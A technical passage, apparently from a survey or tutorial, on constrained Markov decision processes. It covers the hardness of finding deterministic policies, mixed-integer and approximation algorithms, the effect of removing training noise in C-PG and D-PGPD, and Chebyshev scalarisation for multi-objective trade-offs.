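2. Each arrow out of a node becomes an action, which moves the agent along that arrow with certainty.
3. The agent starts at a chosen node s₀. It earns 1 every time it leaves s₀ and nothing anywhere else.
4. The discount factor γ is ½.

(If some node has no outgoing arrow, the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle and there is nothing left to decide.)

A stationary deterministic policy picks one arrow at each node, so the agent's whole route is fixed. If the agent never returns to s₀, it earns 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, so the policy's value is 1. If it first returns after m steps, it must then repeat the same loop for ever, because its choices depend only on the node it is at. It earns 1 at steps 0, m, 2m and so on, which gives a value of

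1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ)

The loop can't pass through any node twice. If the agent revisited another node before returning to s₀, it would repeat the steps between those two visits forever and never reach s₀. The loop therefore contains m different nodes, so m is at most N, and it equals N exactly when the loop is a Hamiltonian cycle. Since 1/(1 − γᵐ) decreases as m grows but stays above 1, a stationary deterministic policy has the value 1/(1 − γᴺ) exactly when it traces a Hamiltonian cycle.

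Two constraints can force the return to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ), one requiring it to be at least this value and the other at most. The upper limit can be written as a lower limit on the return from the same reward with its sign reversed. A stationary deterministic policy that satisfies both constraints exists if and only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. A fast method for checking whether such a policy exists could therefore be used to check quickly whether any given graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

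With one constraint, checking feasibility is easy because it only requires maximising the constrained reward, which is an ordinary MDP problem. Finding the best policy is still hard. Suppose the agent must minimise its return while keeping it at or above 1/(1 − γᴺ). The lowest return a stationary deterministic policy can achieve under this constraint equals the threshold exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

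In an example graph with four nodes, the arrows run from s₀ to A, from A to s₀ and B, from B to C, and from C to B and s₀. The target is 1/(1 − 1/16) = 16/15.

| Choice at A | Choice at C | Route from s₀ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| To s₀ | Either | Returns every 2 steps | 4/3 |
| To B | To B | Never returns | 1 |
| To B | To s₀ | Returns every 4 steps | 16/15 |

The third policy traces the Hamiltonian cycle. If we delete the arrow from C to s₀, there is no such cycle, and no stationary deterministic policy reaches 16/15. But a mixture that follows the first policy with probability 1/5 and the second with probability 4/5 still has value 16/15. An agent that may randomise can therefore meet both constraints with or without the cycle, so we can't tell whether the cycle exists by solving the stochastic problem.

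The proof depends on telling nearly equal values apart. In a graph with 30 nodes, a loop through all of them and a loop through 29 have values that differ by about one part in a billion. A method that is allowed a small error doesn't have to distinguish them, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast approximation.

The Hamiltonian cycle argument also depends on the policy being stationary. In a graph with an arrow from B back to A, an agent with memory could go from s₀ to A, B, A and back to s₀. This takes four steps and has the right value, but it isn't a Hamiltonian cycle. The problem is still hard for agents with memory, though. McMahan and Zhu show that a constrained MDP with a single state can encode the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. At each step the agent either leaves the next item or takes it, receiving its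 value as reward and its weight as cost. Nothing here is random, so a deterministic agent learns nothing from its history, and limiting its average cost is the same as limiting its cost on every run. The knapsack problem is also NP-hard, but fast methods can come as close to the best solution as one likes.

### Adding switches to the linear program

Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs with Multiple Rewards*, find an exact solution by adding integer variables to the linear program. Each pair of state and action gets a switch Δ(s, a), which must be either 0 or 1. Two further sets of constraints connect the switches to the occupancy measure:

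ν(s, a) ≤ Δ(s, a) for every pair, and Σₐ Δ(s, a) ≤ 1 for every state

The agent can spend time on an action only if that action's switch is on, and only one switch per state can be on. Since no share of time exceeds 1, the first inequality doesn't restrict an action whose switch is on. The result is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Solvers for such programs usually let the switches take fractional values at first, and then fix them one at a time. For the running example with a threshold of 12, the search could go like this:

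1. With fractional switches allowed, the best policy mixes a₁ and a₂ and earns 18. No deterministic policy can earn more.
2. If the switch for a₁ is on, the agent must always take a₁, which misses the threshold.
3. If it is off, the best mixture of a₂ and a₃ earns 9, so no remaining policy can earn more than 9.
4. Always taking a₃ also misses the threshold, so only a₂ is left, and it earns 0.

The upper limits save work in larger problems. If the solver had already found a feasible policy that earned 10, it could have stopped at step 3 without checking a₂ and a₃ separately. But when the limits are loose, it may have to try a huge number of combinations. The MDP with ten states and three actions needs only 30 switches. With 100 states it needs 300, and there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ stationary deterministic policies. Because the problem is NP-hard, no solver can handle every problem of this kind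 in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The method also requires the transition probabilities, and it handles only constraints that are linear in the occupancy measure, which means limits on averages. It searches only stationary policies, so it misses the deterministic schedule that earns 18 in the running example.

The method lets the designer impose several constraints at once. Dolgov and Durfee developed it for agents that have limited resources and objectives with different discount factors, a case for which they knew of no computationally feasible algorithm. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) extends it to an agent that must reach a target with the highest possible probability while keeping its discounted cost low. The probability of reaching the target isn't discounted, so the time an agent spends on an action may exceed 1. The program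 therefore needs another upper limit, based on the largest expected number of steps any suitable policy takes to reach the target. For ten states and three actions, this version uses 30 switches and 900 continuous variables.

### Demanding a return instead of limiting a cost

McMahan's 2024 algorithm runs in polynomial time by allowing a return slightly below the optimum. It applies to problems with a fixed number of steps, H, and to deterministic policies that may use memory.

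In an ordinary MDP, the agent can plan backwards from the last step. An expectation constraint prevents this, because what the agent can afford to spend in one state depends on what it would have spent in states that this run never reaches, as in Haviv's example. The algorithm gets around the problem in five steps:

1. It swaps the objective and the constraint. Instead of maximising return within a budget B, it minimises the cost of earning at least some amount v. If v is the best return that the budget allows, the cheapest policy that earns v also solves the original problem.
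2. It adds the demand to the state. In the pair (s, v), the agent is in state s and must earn v on average from there on.
3. It lets the agent pass the demand on. Along with an action a, the agent chooses a demand v(s′) for each possible next state s′. These have to satisfy r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v.
4. It works backwards from the last step to find the lowest cost of meeting each demand: C(s, v) = min over actions and demands of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) C(s′, v(s′)) ]. After the last step, a demand of zero or less costs nothing, and a positive demand has infinite cost because the agent can no longer meet it.
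5. It looks up the highest demand at the start whose cost is within the budget.

Once the agent has decided how much return it must earn from each next state, it can minimise the cost from each one separately. This leaves an ordinary MDP with one cost and no constraint, so some deterministic policy is optimal. To follow this policy in the original MDP, the agent needs to remember only its current demand, which is the return it must still earn. The last step also removes the need to know the best return in advance.

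### One update, worked through

The difficulty is now in the third step, because the agent has to choose demands for all the next states together. Suppose a robot's next delivery earns 1 and uses 1 unit of battery. Afterwards, traffic is light with probability 0.75 and heavy with probability 0.25. In either state the robot can demand a further return of 0, 10 or 20, and earlier calculations have given the lowest cost of each:

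| Demand | Lowest cost in light traffic | Lowest cost in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 20 | 12 | 20 |

The robot's current demand is 11. There are nine combinations of demands, including these four:

| Demand in light traffic | Demand in heavy traffic | Expected return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 13.5 | 9 |
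| 20 | 0 | 16 | 10 |

For example, demanding 10 in both states gives a return of 1 + 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 11 and a cost of 1 + 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6. This is the lowest cost of any combination that returns at least 11, so C is 6 for this action and demand.

Checking every combination of demands is easy with two next states, but 20 next states with three possible demands each give about 3.5 billion combinations. Choosing among them is a form of the knapsack problem. Each demand adds some return and some cost, and the goal is to find the lowest-cost combination that provides enough return. McMahan points out that a single update is NP-hard even if each next state has only one possible nonzero demand.

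The remedy also comes from the knapsack problem. The algorithm goes through the next states one at a time and keeps a running total of the return. In the example, the total starts at 1 and becomes 1, 8.5 or 16 after the choice for light traffic. The choice for heavy traffic then adds 0, 2.5 or 5. If two sets of choices lead to the same total, the algorithm needs to work out the best way to continue only once.

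Totals are rarely exactly equal, so the algorithm rounds each one down to a multiple of a small number δ. If the totals lie between 0 and 20 and δ is 1, at most 21 different rounded totals are possible at any point. With 20 next states and three demands in each, the algorithm then needs at most 20 × 21 × 3 = 1,260 additions for each action instead of billions.

Rounding can make a choice seem to miss the demand when it actually meets it. Suppose the demand is 11 and δ = 1. Demanding 10 in light traffic gives a total of 8.5, which is rounded down to 8. Demanding 10 in heavy traffic as well adds 2.5, and the new total of 10.5 is rounded down to 10. Without rounding, the total would be 11. To avoid rejecting such choices, the algorithm relaxes the demand by δ(S + 1), where S is the number of states. If light and heavy traffic are the only two states, it accepts any rounded total of at least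 8.

This also allows the combination of 10 and 0, whose rounded total is exactly 8. Its cost is only 4, so the algorithm picks it, and the robot earns 8.5 instead of 11. With δ = 0.5, the algorithm would accept only totals of at least 9.5 and would pick the right combination. Rounding can therefore make the return too low, but it never raises the cost above the exact minimum, which is 6 here, because relaxing the demand adds choices without removing any.

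### What the approximation guarantees

These errors add up over the steps and the states, so McMahan sets δ = ε/(H(S + 1) + 1), where ε is the loss of return that the designer will accept. The algorithm then either reports correctly that no deterministic policy meets the budget, or it returns a deterministic policy with

expected return ≥ V\* − ε and cost ≤ B

where V\* is now the best expected return of any deterministic policy within the budget. Only the return is approximate, and the policy keeps to the budget exactly.

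The running time is at most proportional to H⁷S⁵A(r/ε)³, where A is the number of actions and r is the size of the largest reward. A faster version reduces this bound to H⁵S⁴A(r/ε)², so halving ε multiplies it by 4 and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 32. Both bounds are polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the MDP, so the method is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. If all rewards are non-negative, the algorithm can instead guarantee a return of at least (1 − ε)V\*, and very large rewards then slow it down much less.

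A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. With ten states, three actions, ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the faster bound is 3 × 10¹¹ operations before constant factors, which is a lot for such a small MDP. Checking every deterministic policy that depends on the state and the time would still take far more, since there are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ of them.

The guarantee is relative to the best deterministic policy, which may be much worse than the best stochastic one, as in Szepesvári's two-state example. No algorithm that must return a deterministic policy can avoid this loss.

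McMahan extends the method to discounted problems by ignoring everything after a certain step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the rewards after the first 44 steps add up to less than 0.1 after discounting. The agent must always have a zero-cost action, since otherwise it might exceed the budget after the cutoff.

### Which constraints the algorithm can handle

The same five steps work for almost-sure and anytime constraints if the fourth step combines costs differently. For an almost-sure constraint, the algorithm replaces the average cost over next states with the highest cost among the possible next states. If every run in the robot example had to stay within the cost limit, demanding 10 in both kinds of traffic would cost 1 + max(4, 8) = 9 instead of 6. For an anytime constraint, the algorithm also counts a negative future cost as zero, so that refuelling later can't make up for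 running out of fuel now. McMahan's result shows that deterministic policies can be approximated in polynomial time under any one of these three constraints. For expectation constraints, this had been an open question for nearly 25 years.

Under almost-sure and anytime constraints, allowing randomness leaves the problem just as hard, because it can't improve on the best deterministic policy with memory. The difficulty depends on how many different total costs the agent can accumulate. If every cost is a whole number between 0 and 10, there are at most 10H + 1 possible totals in H steps, and adding the accumulated cost to the state gives an exact solution in polynomial time. If the costs have many digits, the number of totals can double at every step.

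McMahan and Zhu prove that finding any feasible policy under two anytime constraints is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can provide the 2024 guarantee in that case unless P = NP. To see why, suppose an agent assigns jobs of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 hours to two workers, neither of whom may work more than 15 hours. Each job is one step, and each worker's hours are one cost. The jobs total 30 hours, so the agent must give each worker exactly 15, with 8 and 7 going to one and 6, 5 and 4 to the other. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is another classic NP-hard problem.

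Accepting a lower return doesn't make the problem easier, because even a policy with a very low return has to be feasible, and finding a feasible policy already solves the splitting problem. If the limits applied only to average hours, a stochastic policy could assign each job by a fair coin toss, which gives each worker 15 hours on average.

McMahan cites a 2011 proof by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor that finding even one feasible policy is also NP-hard under a single chance constraint. Approximating the return alone therefore cannot avoid the difficulty.

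### What a slightly larger budget buys

These results rule out fast algorithms that stay within every budget. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives a fast algorithm for the case where the policy may exceed its budgets by a small amount ε. The policy it returns earns at least as much as the best one within the original budgets. The algorithm also handles chance constraints and combinations of different constraints, as long as the number of constraints is fixed.

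The method is like the earlier one, except that each state carries a budget b for the cost from there on instead of a demand for return. The agent chooses an action and divides the budget among the next states so that, for an expectation constraint, c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b. The algorithm again goes through the next states one at a time, but it now rounds costs and relaxes the budget. It never discards a choice that the original budget allows, so it loses no return, but it may accept choices that slightly exceed that budget.

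| | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | At most ε below the best deterministic policy | At least that of the best deterministic policy |
| Cost | Within the budget | At most ε over each budget |
| Constraints | One expectation, almost-sure or anytime constraint | These and chance constraints, in any fixed number |

In the scheduling problem, a tolerance of one hour would make a split of 14 and 16 hours acceptable. More importantly, the splitting problem is hard only if the numbers have many digits, and a tolerance makes the later digits irrelevant. For a chance constraint, the tolerance applies to both the budget and the probability of exceeding it, so the probability of exceeding the budget by more than ε may be up to ε higher than the original limit.

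Each additional constraint makes the algorithm much slower. With m constraints, the bound on its running time is proportional to H⁶ᵐ⁺¹S⁴ᵐ⁺²A(k/ε)³ᵐ, where k is the range of the costs. Doubling the number of steps, H, multiplies the bound by 128 if there is one constraint and by 8,192 if there are two. McMahan also proves that if the number of constraints can grow with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that exceeds each budget by at most ε is NP-hard, however large ε is.

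The 2025 paper extends the method to continuous states for expectation, almost-sure and anytime constraints, provided that rewards, costs and transition probabilities change smoothly with the state. For continuous states, both return and cost are approximate. In a test on the knapsack problem, the original algorithm almost always stayed within the budget and ran faster than the textbook approximation scheme. A version that learned how to divide the budget was faster still but exceeded the budget more often.

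A designer who can't accept any excess could run the 2025 algorithm with a budget of B − ε. The resulting policy stays within B, but its return is guaranteed only to match that of the best deterministic policy under the smaller budget. That may be much lower than the best return possible under B, because the best deterministic return can drop suddenly when the budget shrinks slightly. With a single expectation constraint, the 2024 algorithm avoids this risk because it doesn't need to tighten the budget.

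## Can a policy be trained with randomness and deployed without it?

McMahan's algorithms require the transition probabilities in advance. An agent that learns by trial and error usually trains a stochastic policy instead, because it can only find out what an action does by taking it. After training, engineers often remove the randomness by having the agent take the most likely action in each state or, if its actions are numbers such as steering angles, the mean action. In an ordinary MDP this usually does little harm, since the agent never needs to randomise. Under a constraint, removing the randomness can make a policy that kept to the limit exceed it.

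### When the most likely action breaks the constraint

In Szepesvári's two-state example, suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6. The optimal policy then stays there with probability 1/3 and moves with probability 2/3. It earns V₀ = 0.8 and has V₁ = 0, which just meets the constraint V₁ ≥ 0. An agent that always takes this policy's more likely action always moves. It earns V₀ = 1, but V₁ falls to 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, which violates the constraint.

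Removing the randomness can also produce a policy that is feasible but suboptimal. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, the optimal policy is more likely to stay, but always staying earns only half as much. The more likely action changes at a starting probability of 2/3, where the optimal policy chooses both actions with equal probability. Just below that point, removing the randomness lowers V₁ to almost −1/3.

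Training for longer doesn't help, because the policy that fails here is already exactly optimal. Removing the randomness is fairly harmless only if the policy is almost deterministic. Suppose it takes its most likely action with probability at least 0.999 in every state. Over 100 steps, at most 10% of runs include any other action, so removing the randomness changes the average cost by at most a tenth of the largest possible cost of a run. However, an optimal constrained policy often has a state where its probabilities are far from 0 and 1, because it mixes actions there to meet the threshold exactly.

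### When the mean action is good enough

Removing randomness from a policy often does less harm when actions are continuous, because there may be an intermediate action between any two. Suppose the agent on the left could move part of the way, and that moving a fraction x earned x on the first reward and −x on the constrained one. Always moving two thirds of the way would then earn the same on both rewards as moving the full distance with probability 2/3 does on average.

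The mean action can even be better than the random one. A car that drives at 10 or 30 metres per second with equal probability averages 20. If it burns fuel in proportion to the square of its speed, it uses 500 units per second on average, but 400 at a steady 20. For a single decision, replacing a random action with its mean never lowers the expected reward if the reward is concave in the action (its graph bends downwards), and never raises the expected cost if the cost is convex (its graph bends upwards).

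Without these shapes, the mean can be a bad choice. For example, if a robot steers left or right around an obstacle, averaging the two angles can steer it into the obstacle. The mean can also break a constraint when the cost jumps suddenly. Suppose any action above 0.5 costs 1, all others are free, and the average cost must not exceed 0.6. A policy with a mean of 0.51 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 costs about 0.54, which is within the limit. Without the noise, it costs 1, which is over the limit. Training with less noise doesn't prevent this, since a policy with a mean of 0.501 and a standard deviation of 0.01 also costs about 0.54 with noise and 1 without it.

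### How far return and cost can move

Montenegro and colleagues give conditions under which removing the noise is nearly harmless. They start from a deterministic policy with adjustable parameters θ, which might be the weights of a neural network, and consider two ways of adding noise during training:

- With action noise, the agent adds a fresh random number to each component of its action at every step.
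- With parameter noise, it adds random numbers to θ once, before the run, and then follows the resulting deterministic policy throughout, much as with a mixture policy.

In both cases, the noise averages zero, and its typical size is at most σ√d, where σ sets the noise level and d is the number of components that receive noise. If shifting the actions or parameters by one unit changes an expected return or cost by at most L, then removing the noise changes it by at most

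Lσ√d

A designer who knew L could therefore tighten the training limit by this amount and be sure that the noise-free policy would satisfy the original limit. No finite L exists for the edge in the last example, because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point.

The bound also shows when each kind of noise is preferable. A simulated swimmer in the paper's experiments has eight sensor readings and two actions. Its policy computes each action as a weighted sum of the readings, so it has 16 parameters. At σ = 0.1, the typical size of the noise is 0.4 for parameter noise and 0.14 for action noise. For a network with a million parameters, parameter noise at the same σ would have a typical size of 100. But the agent draws action noise at every step, so its effects can add up, and L grows with the length of the run.

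### The C-PG updates

C-PG, the training method in the same paper, treats every objective as a cost. Let J₀ be the expected total of the main reward with its sign reversed, J₁ the expected total cost, and b its limit. With one constraint, the regularised Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = J₀(θ) + λ (J₁(θ) − b) − ½ωλ²

where ω is a small positive number. After each batch of runs with the noisy policy, C-PG makes two updates:

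1. It moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers L fastest.
2. It changes λ to λ + ζ(J₁ − b − ωλ), where ζ is a step size, and keeps the result between 0 and a fixed maximum.

The noise allows C-PG to estimate the direction in the first update. Suppose θ is a single number and σ = 0.1. One run with noise of +0.1 has a cost of 5, and another with −0.1 has a cost of 3. The method multiplies each cost by its noise, averages the products and divides by σ², which gives ½(0.5 − 0.3)/0.01 = 10, the slope between the two runs. With a tenth of the noise, a chance difference in cost between the two runs would distort the estimated slope ten times as much. Less noise therefore makes the final switch safer but slows learning.

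The term ωλ pulls the multiplier towards 0. This damps the oscillations that affect ordinary primal-dual methods, but it also biases the result. The multiplier can settle at a positive value only if J₁ − b = ωλ, so the policy exceeds its limit by ωλ. Lu and colleagues derive the same relationship for the exact solution of their own regularised problem. In the two-state example the optimal multiplier is 1, so ω = 0.01 leaves V₁ at −0.01. Training against a slightly stricter limit corrects the violation.

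In the convergence theory, the policy changes much more slowly than the multiplier, as in the version of Szepesvári's simulation that settled down.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The main assumption is gradient domination. For every θ and λ, and some ψ between 1 and 2,

‖∇L‖^ψ ≥ α (L − min L) − β

where ‖∇L‖ is the steepness of L as θ changes, min L is its lowest value over all θ for the same λ, α is positive and β is zero or positive. If β is 0, the method can't get stuck at a poor policy, because L is flat only where it is lowest. The function x² satisfies the condition with ψ = 2, since its steepness squared is 4x², four times its height above the minimum. A positive β allows for some remaining error.

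The theorem also assumes that the Lagrangian for deterministic policies has a saddle point, which is a policy and a multiplier that are each best against the other. A saddle point implies a duality gap of zero. In the two-state example with a starting probability of 0.6, the best stochastic policy achieves 0.8 and the best deterministic one 0.4. The gap is therefore 0.4, so there is no saddle point and the theorem does not cover this counterexample.

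Under these conditions and some smoothness assumptions, Montenegro and colleagues bound the number of runs that C-PG needs. To bring the noisy policy's loss and constraint violation down to about ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ runs if ψ = 1 and 1/ε⁴ if ψ = 2, ignoring logarithmic factors and taking β as 0. For the noise-free policy, they set both ω and σ proportional to ε, and the smaller noise raises the bounds to 1/ε⁸ and 1/ε⁶.

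Even then, if σ and ω shrink in proportion, the theorem guarantees only that the deterministic policy is within a constant of the optimum, as the paper acknowledges, and not within ε. One term in the error bound is proportional to σ/ω, because the largest multiplier that C-PG allows is proportional to 1/ω, and this ratio stays the same as σ and ω shrink. Making σ proportional to ε² would remove the constant, but the paper's formula would then require on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ runs for ψ = 1. The bound may be pessimistic, since the multiplier can stay far below its permitted maximum, which is 10,000 times the largest possible cost of a run when ω = 0.0001.

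### Costs and returns after the noise is gone

Montenegro and colleagues tested C-PG with both kinds of noise, repeating each experiment five times:

| Task | Compared with | Effect of removing the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the centre of a 7 × 7 grid while avoiding walls | NPG-PD and RPG-PD | Return and cost almost unchanged (action noise only) |
| Steer a linear system to the origin with limited effort | Versions of the same two methods for continuous actions | Similar returns, but clearly lower cost with action noise |
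| Navigate a robot with limited velocity | AD-PGPD and PGDual | Smaller constraint violations, especially with parameter noise |
| Control a simulated swimmer and a one-legged hopper | Different noise levels | Larger change in cost when the noise was larger |

NPG-PD and PGDual are earlier primal-dual methods, and AD-PGPD is a version of Rozada and colleagues' method. On the grid and the linear system, C-PG needed fewer runs than its competitors, which use extra runs to estimate the values of states and actions. In the robot task, C-PG converged faster and satisfied the constraint more reliably.

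The cost on the linear system drops when the noise is removed because the cost is quadratic in the action. Each step costs 0.9x² + 0.1y², where x and y are the two components of the action, and the noise in each has a variance of 0.001. The noise therefore adds 0.001 to the expected cost of every step, whatever the mean action, or 0.05 over 50 undiscounted steps. That is a quarter of the limit of 0.2 that Montenegro and colleagues used in one experiment on this system. In that experiment, the policies trained with action noise always kept to the limit once the noise was removed.

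In the swimmer task, the cost of a step is how far the action lies outside its allowed range of −1 to 1 in each component. At the highest action noise (variance 1), an agent whose mean action was always 0 would still incur a cost of about 30 over 100 steps, against a limit of 50. Because the noise uses up so much of the limit during training, the noise-free policy may be more cautious than necessary. Learning is slower with very little noise, and too much parameter noise also impaired it. The best deterministic policies within the limit came from intermediate noise levels.

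The costs in these continuous tasks are all convex in the action, which favours the mean action. The results therefore don't show what would happen with a cost like the one that jumps at 0.5.

### Learning a deterministic policy directly

Rozada and colleagues train a deterministic policy from the start, so they don't need to switch from a stochastic one at deployment. This is possible in principle because they proved that the duality gap for deterministic policies is zero in an atomless MDP.

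Knowing the optimal multiplier is still not enough to find the policy, so their method, D-PGPD, searches for a saddle point. To make this easier, it subtracts a penalty for large actions from the reward and adds one for large multipliers to the Lagrangian. At each step, it updates the policy and the multiplier at the same time:

new π(s) = the action a that maximises A(s, a) − ‖a − π(s)‖²/(2η)

new λ = λ − η (V₁ − θ + τλ), kept between 0 and a fixed maximum

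θ is again the threshold, η is the step size and τ sets the strength of the penalties. A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s, which is how much more reward the agent would get by taking a once than by following its current policy throughout. That reward includes the multiplier term and the penalty.

The squared distance keeps the new action close to the old one. For example, if the current action is 0, the advantage is 4 − (a − 2)² and η = ½, the method maximises 4 − (a − 2)² − a² and moves to a = 1, halfway to the best action, a = 2.

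For D-PGPD to converge, the action values must be concave in the action, at least after subtracting a quadratic term. This holds in linear systems with concave rewards, such as a vehicle that must reach a point without using too much energy. This requirement rules out most problems with two good actions and a bad one between them. Suppose steering by a scores −(a² − 1)², so that −1 and 1 are equally good and 0 leads into an obstacle. Subtracting 2a² is just enough to make the score concave, but the resulting function, −a⁴ − 1, is highest at 0. If D-PGPD needs such a term, its guarantee includes an error proportional to the optimal policy's expected discounted total of squared actions.

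The first experiment was the robot task from the table, in which an agent has to reach the origin of a plane while keeping its velocity within a limit. Random disturbances affect its motion, and it doesn't know how its actions change its position. Rozada and colleagues used AD-PGPD, which approximates the action values by a weighted sum of chosen features, and compared it with PGDual over 40,000 training steps. AD-PGPD's oscillations died down, and it reached a feasible policy with little variation in return. PGDual's average return was similar, but its policies kept fluctuating and violated the constraint.

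In the second task, the agent had to bring a moving fluid to rest within a limit on total control effort. The results were similar after 10,000 training steps. This test is the more encouraging one because the argument for concavity in linear systems doesn't apply to the fluid's equations, which contain squared terms.

Montenegro and colleagues later repeated the navigation experiment, adding C-PG, and described both AD-PGPD and PGDual as unstable. The comparison isn't exact because C-PG optimised an undiscounted total over 100 steps, while the other two optimised a discounted total over 1,000.

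### Exploration and the number of runs

Montenegro and colleagues object that D-PGPD relies on noise in the environment to explore. A deterministic agent that always brakes at a certain distance never learns what happens if it brakes earlier or later. The objection applies to a robot that learns during ordinary operation, but less to the version that Rozada and colleagues analyse. That version learns in a simulator, where runs start from states and actions drawn from a distribution the designer chooses, so the agent tries actions its policy would never take. The guarantee requires this distribution to cover the states that the optimal policy visits, which the designer may not know in advance.

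The other main objection is the number of runs in the guarantee. D-PGPD needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, and estimating the action values accurately enough takes about 1/ε¹² runs per update, which makes 1/ε¹⁸ in total. The table compares this with C-PG, again leaving out logarithmic factors:

| Method | Runs needed | Factor when ε halves |
|---|---|---|
| C-PG, noisy policy, ψ = 1 | 1/ε⁶ | 64 |
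| C-PG, noisy policy, ψ = 2 | 1/ε⁴ | 16 |
| C-PG, noise removed, ψ = 1 | 1/ε⁸, with a constant error left over | 256 |
| C-PG, noise removed, ψ = 2 | 1/ε⁶, with a constant error left over | 64 |
| D-PGPD, learning from runs | 1/ε¹⁸ | 262,144 |

For ε = 0.1, the last row gives 10¹⁸ runs before constant factors, an infeasible number. But this is a worst-case upper bound, and the method may need far fewer. In Montenegro and colleagues' version of the robot task, AD-PGPD used 16 million runs and C-PG used at most a million. The rows also rest on different assumptions (concave action values for D-PGPD, gradient domination for C-PG), so a lower exponent doesn't make C-PG the better choice for every problem.

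Both methods remain far from the known lower limit on the number of samples required. Montenegro and colleagues cite a proof that any method needs at least on the order of 1/ε² samples in finite MDPs with one constraint. They say that D-PGPD handles only a single constraint, though Rozada and colleagues state that their results extend to several.

### Deep networks

C-PG's experiments used linear policies except in the grid task, and the analysis of AD-PGPD covers only linear combinations of features. It is therefore mostly unknown how well the assumptions hold for deep networks, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. One known set of sufficient conditions for gradient domination requires every small change in the parameters to alter the policy noticeably, which isn't true of networks with redundant parameters. The bound on the effect of removing the noise requires smooth returns, but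 a robot's return can change abruptly when it touches the ground or an obstacle.

The theory for C-PG also assumes that σ stays fixed throughout training, whereas practical methods often learn the noise level or reduce it gradually. Montenegro and colleagues report that research has narrowed this gap for unconstrained problems, but that it remains open for constrained ones.

An engineer can test a noise-free network without any of these assumptions by measuring its average cost directly. If the cost of a run has a standard deviation of 10, the average over 400 runs has a standard error of 0.5. The test covers only the conditions in which the engineer ran the policy, but it shows whether removing the noise broke the constraint. If it did, retraining with a somewhat stricter limit or less noise may fix this, provided cost changes smoothly with the actions.

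### Discrete actions

The bound Lσ√d doesn't apply to discrete actions, because there is no small change from one action to another. The policy in the grid experiment had discrete actions, and it barely changed when the randomness was removed. This suggests that it was already close to deterministic wherever that mattered, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this elsewhere.

Training with deterministic policies alone doesn't solve the problem either. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) describes a primal-dual method that picks a deterministic policy at every step, but it measures the method's success against the best mixture of policies, not the best deterministic policy.

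A stricter limit also gives only coarse control over the deployed agent, because the agent's action changes only when another becomes more probable under the trained policy. In the two-state example with a starting probability of 0.6, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.09 makes the trained policy stay more often, but moving is still more likely. The deployed agent therefore always moves, and V₁ remains at −0.2. Once the threshold passes 0.1, the agent always stays, so V₁ jumps to 0.4 and the return falls from 1 to 0.4.

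## How do multi-objective methods find trade-offs that weighted sums miss?

A small change in a constraint's limit can make a deterministic agent's returns jump, so a designer may find it easier to choose from a list of the available deterministic policies and their returns. Weighted sums can't produce the whole list because they miss policies in concave regions of the Pareto front. Other methods can find these policies, but they need more computation, and many users don't need the full list.

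### Which policies does the user need to see?

A coverage set contains a best policy for every preference the user might turn out to have. Roijers and colleagues work out what to compute from three facts about the user:

| User's preferences | Known before planning? | Stochastic policies allowed? | What to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Either | One stationary deterministic policy |
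| Weighted sum | No | Either | Convex coverage set |
| Any increasing function | Yes | No | One deterministic policy, possibly with memory |
| Any increasing function | Yes | Yes | One mixture of stationary deterministic policies |
| Any increasing function | No | No | Pareto coverage set, including policies with memory |
| Any increasing function | No | Yes | Convex coverage set, mixed as needed |

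A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every weighted sum. For every possible policy, a Pareto coverage set contains one that equals or dominates it. In the running example, a₁ and a₂ form a convex coverage set, but a Pareto coverage set of stationary deterministic policies must also include a₃.

Only one row of the table requires a Pareto coverage set, because a user who accepts stochastic policies can mix policies from a convex coverage set instead. However, the mixed policies must be neighbours on the front. If a₃ were worth (20, 20), an even mixture of a₁ and a₂ would be worth only (15, 15), and a₃ would dominate it.

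The table also assumes that users judge policies by their expected returns, not by single runs.

### Minimising the largest shortfall

Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) can select policies in the dips. It starts from the ideal point z, which lists the best return the agent could get in each objective if it ignored the others. In the running example this is (30, 30), which no policy reaches. Each policy's score is its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point, and the lowest score wins:

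max over i of wᵢ (zᵢ − Vᵢ)

Suppose both weights are 1. Repeating a₁ falls 30 short on the second objective, and repeating a₂ falls 30 short on the first. Repeating a₃ falls 20 short on both, so the method selects a₃ because its largest shortfall is the smallest. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the method selects a₂ for w below 0.4, a₃ for w between 0.4 and 0.6, and a₁ for w above 0.6. This comparison covers only stationary deterministic policies. An agent with memory could alternate between a₁ and a₂, which reduces the largest shortfall to about 15.8.

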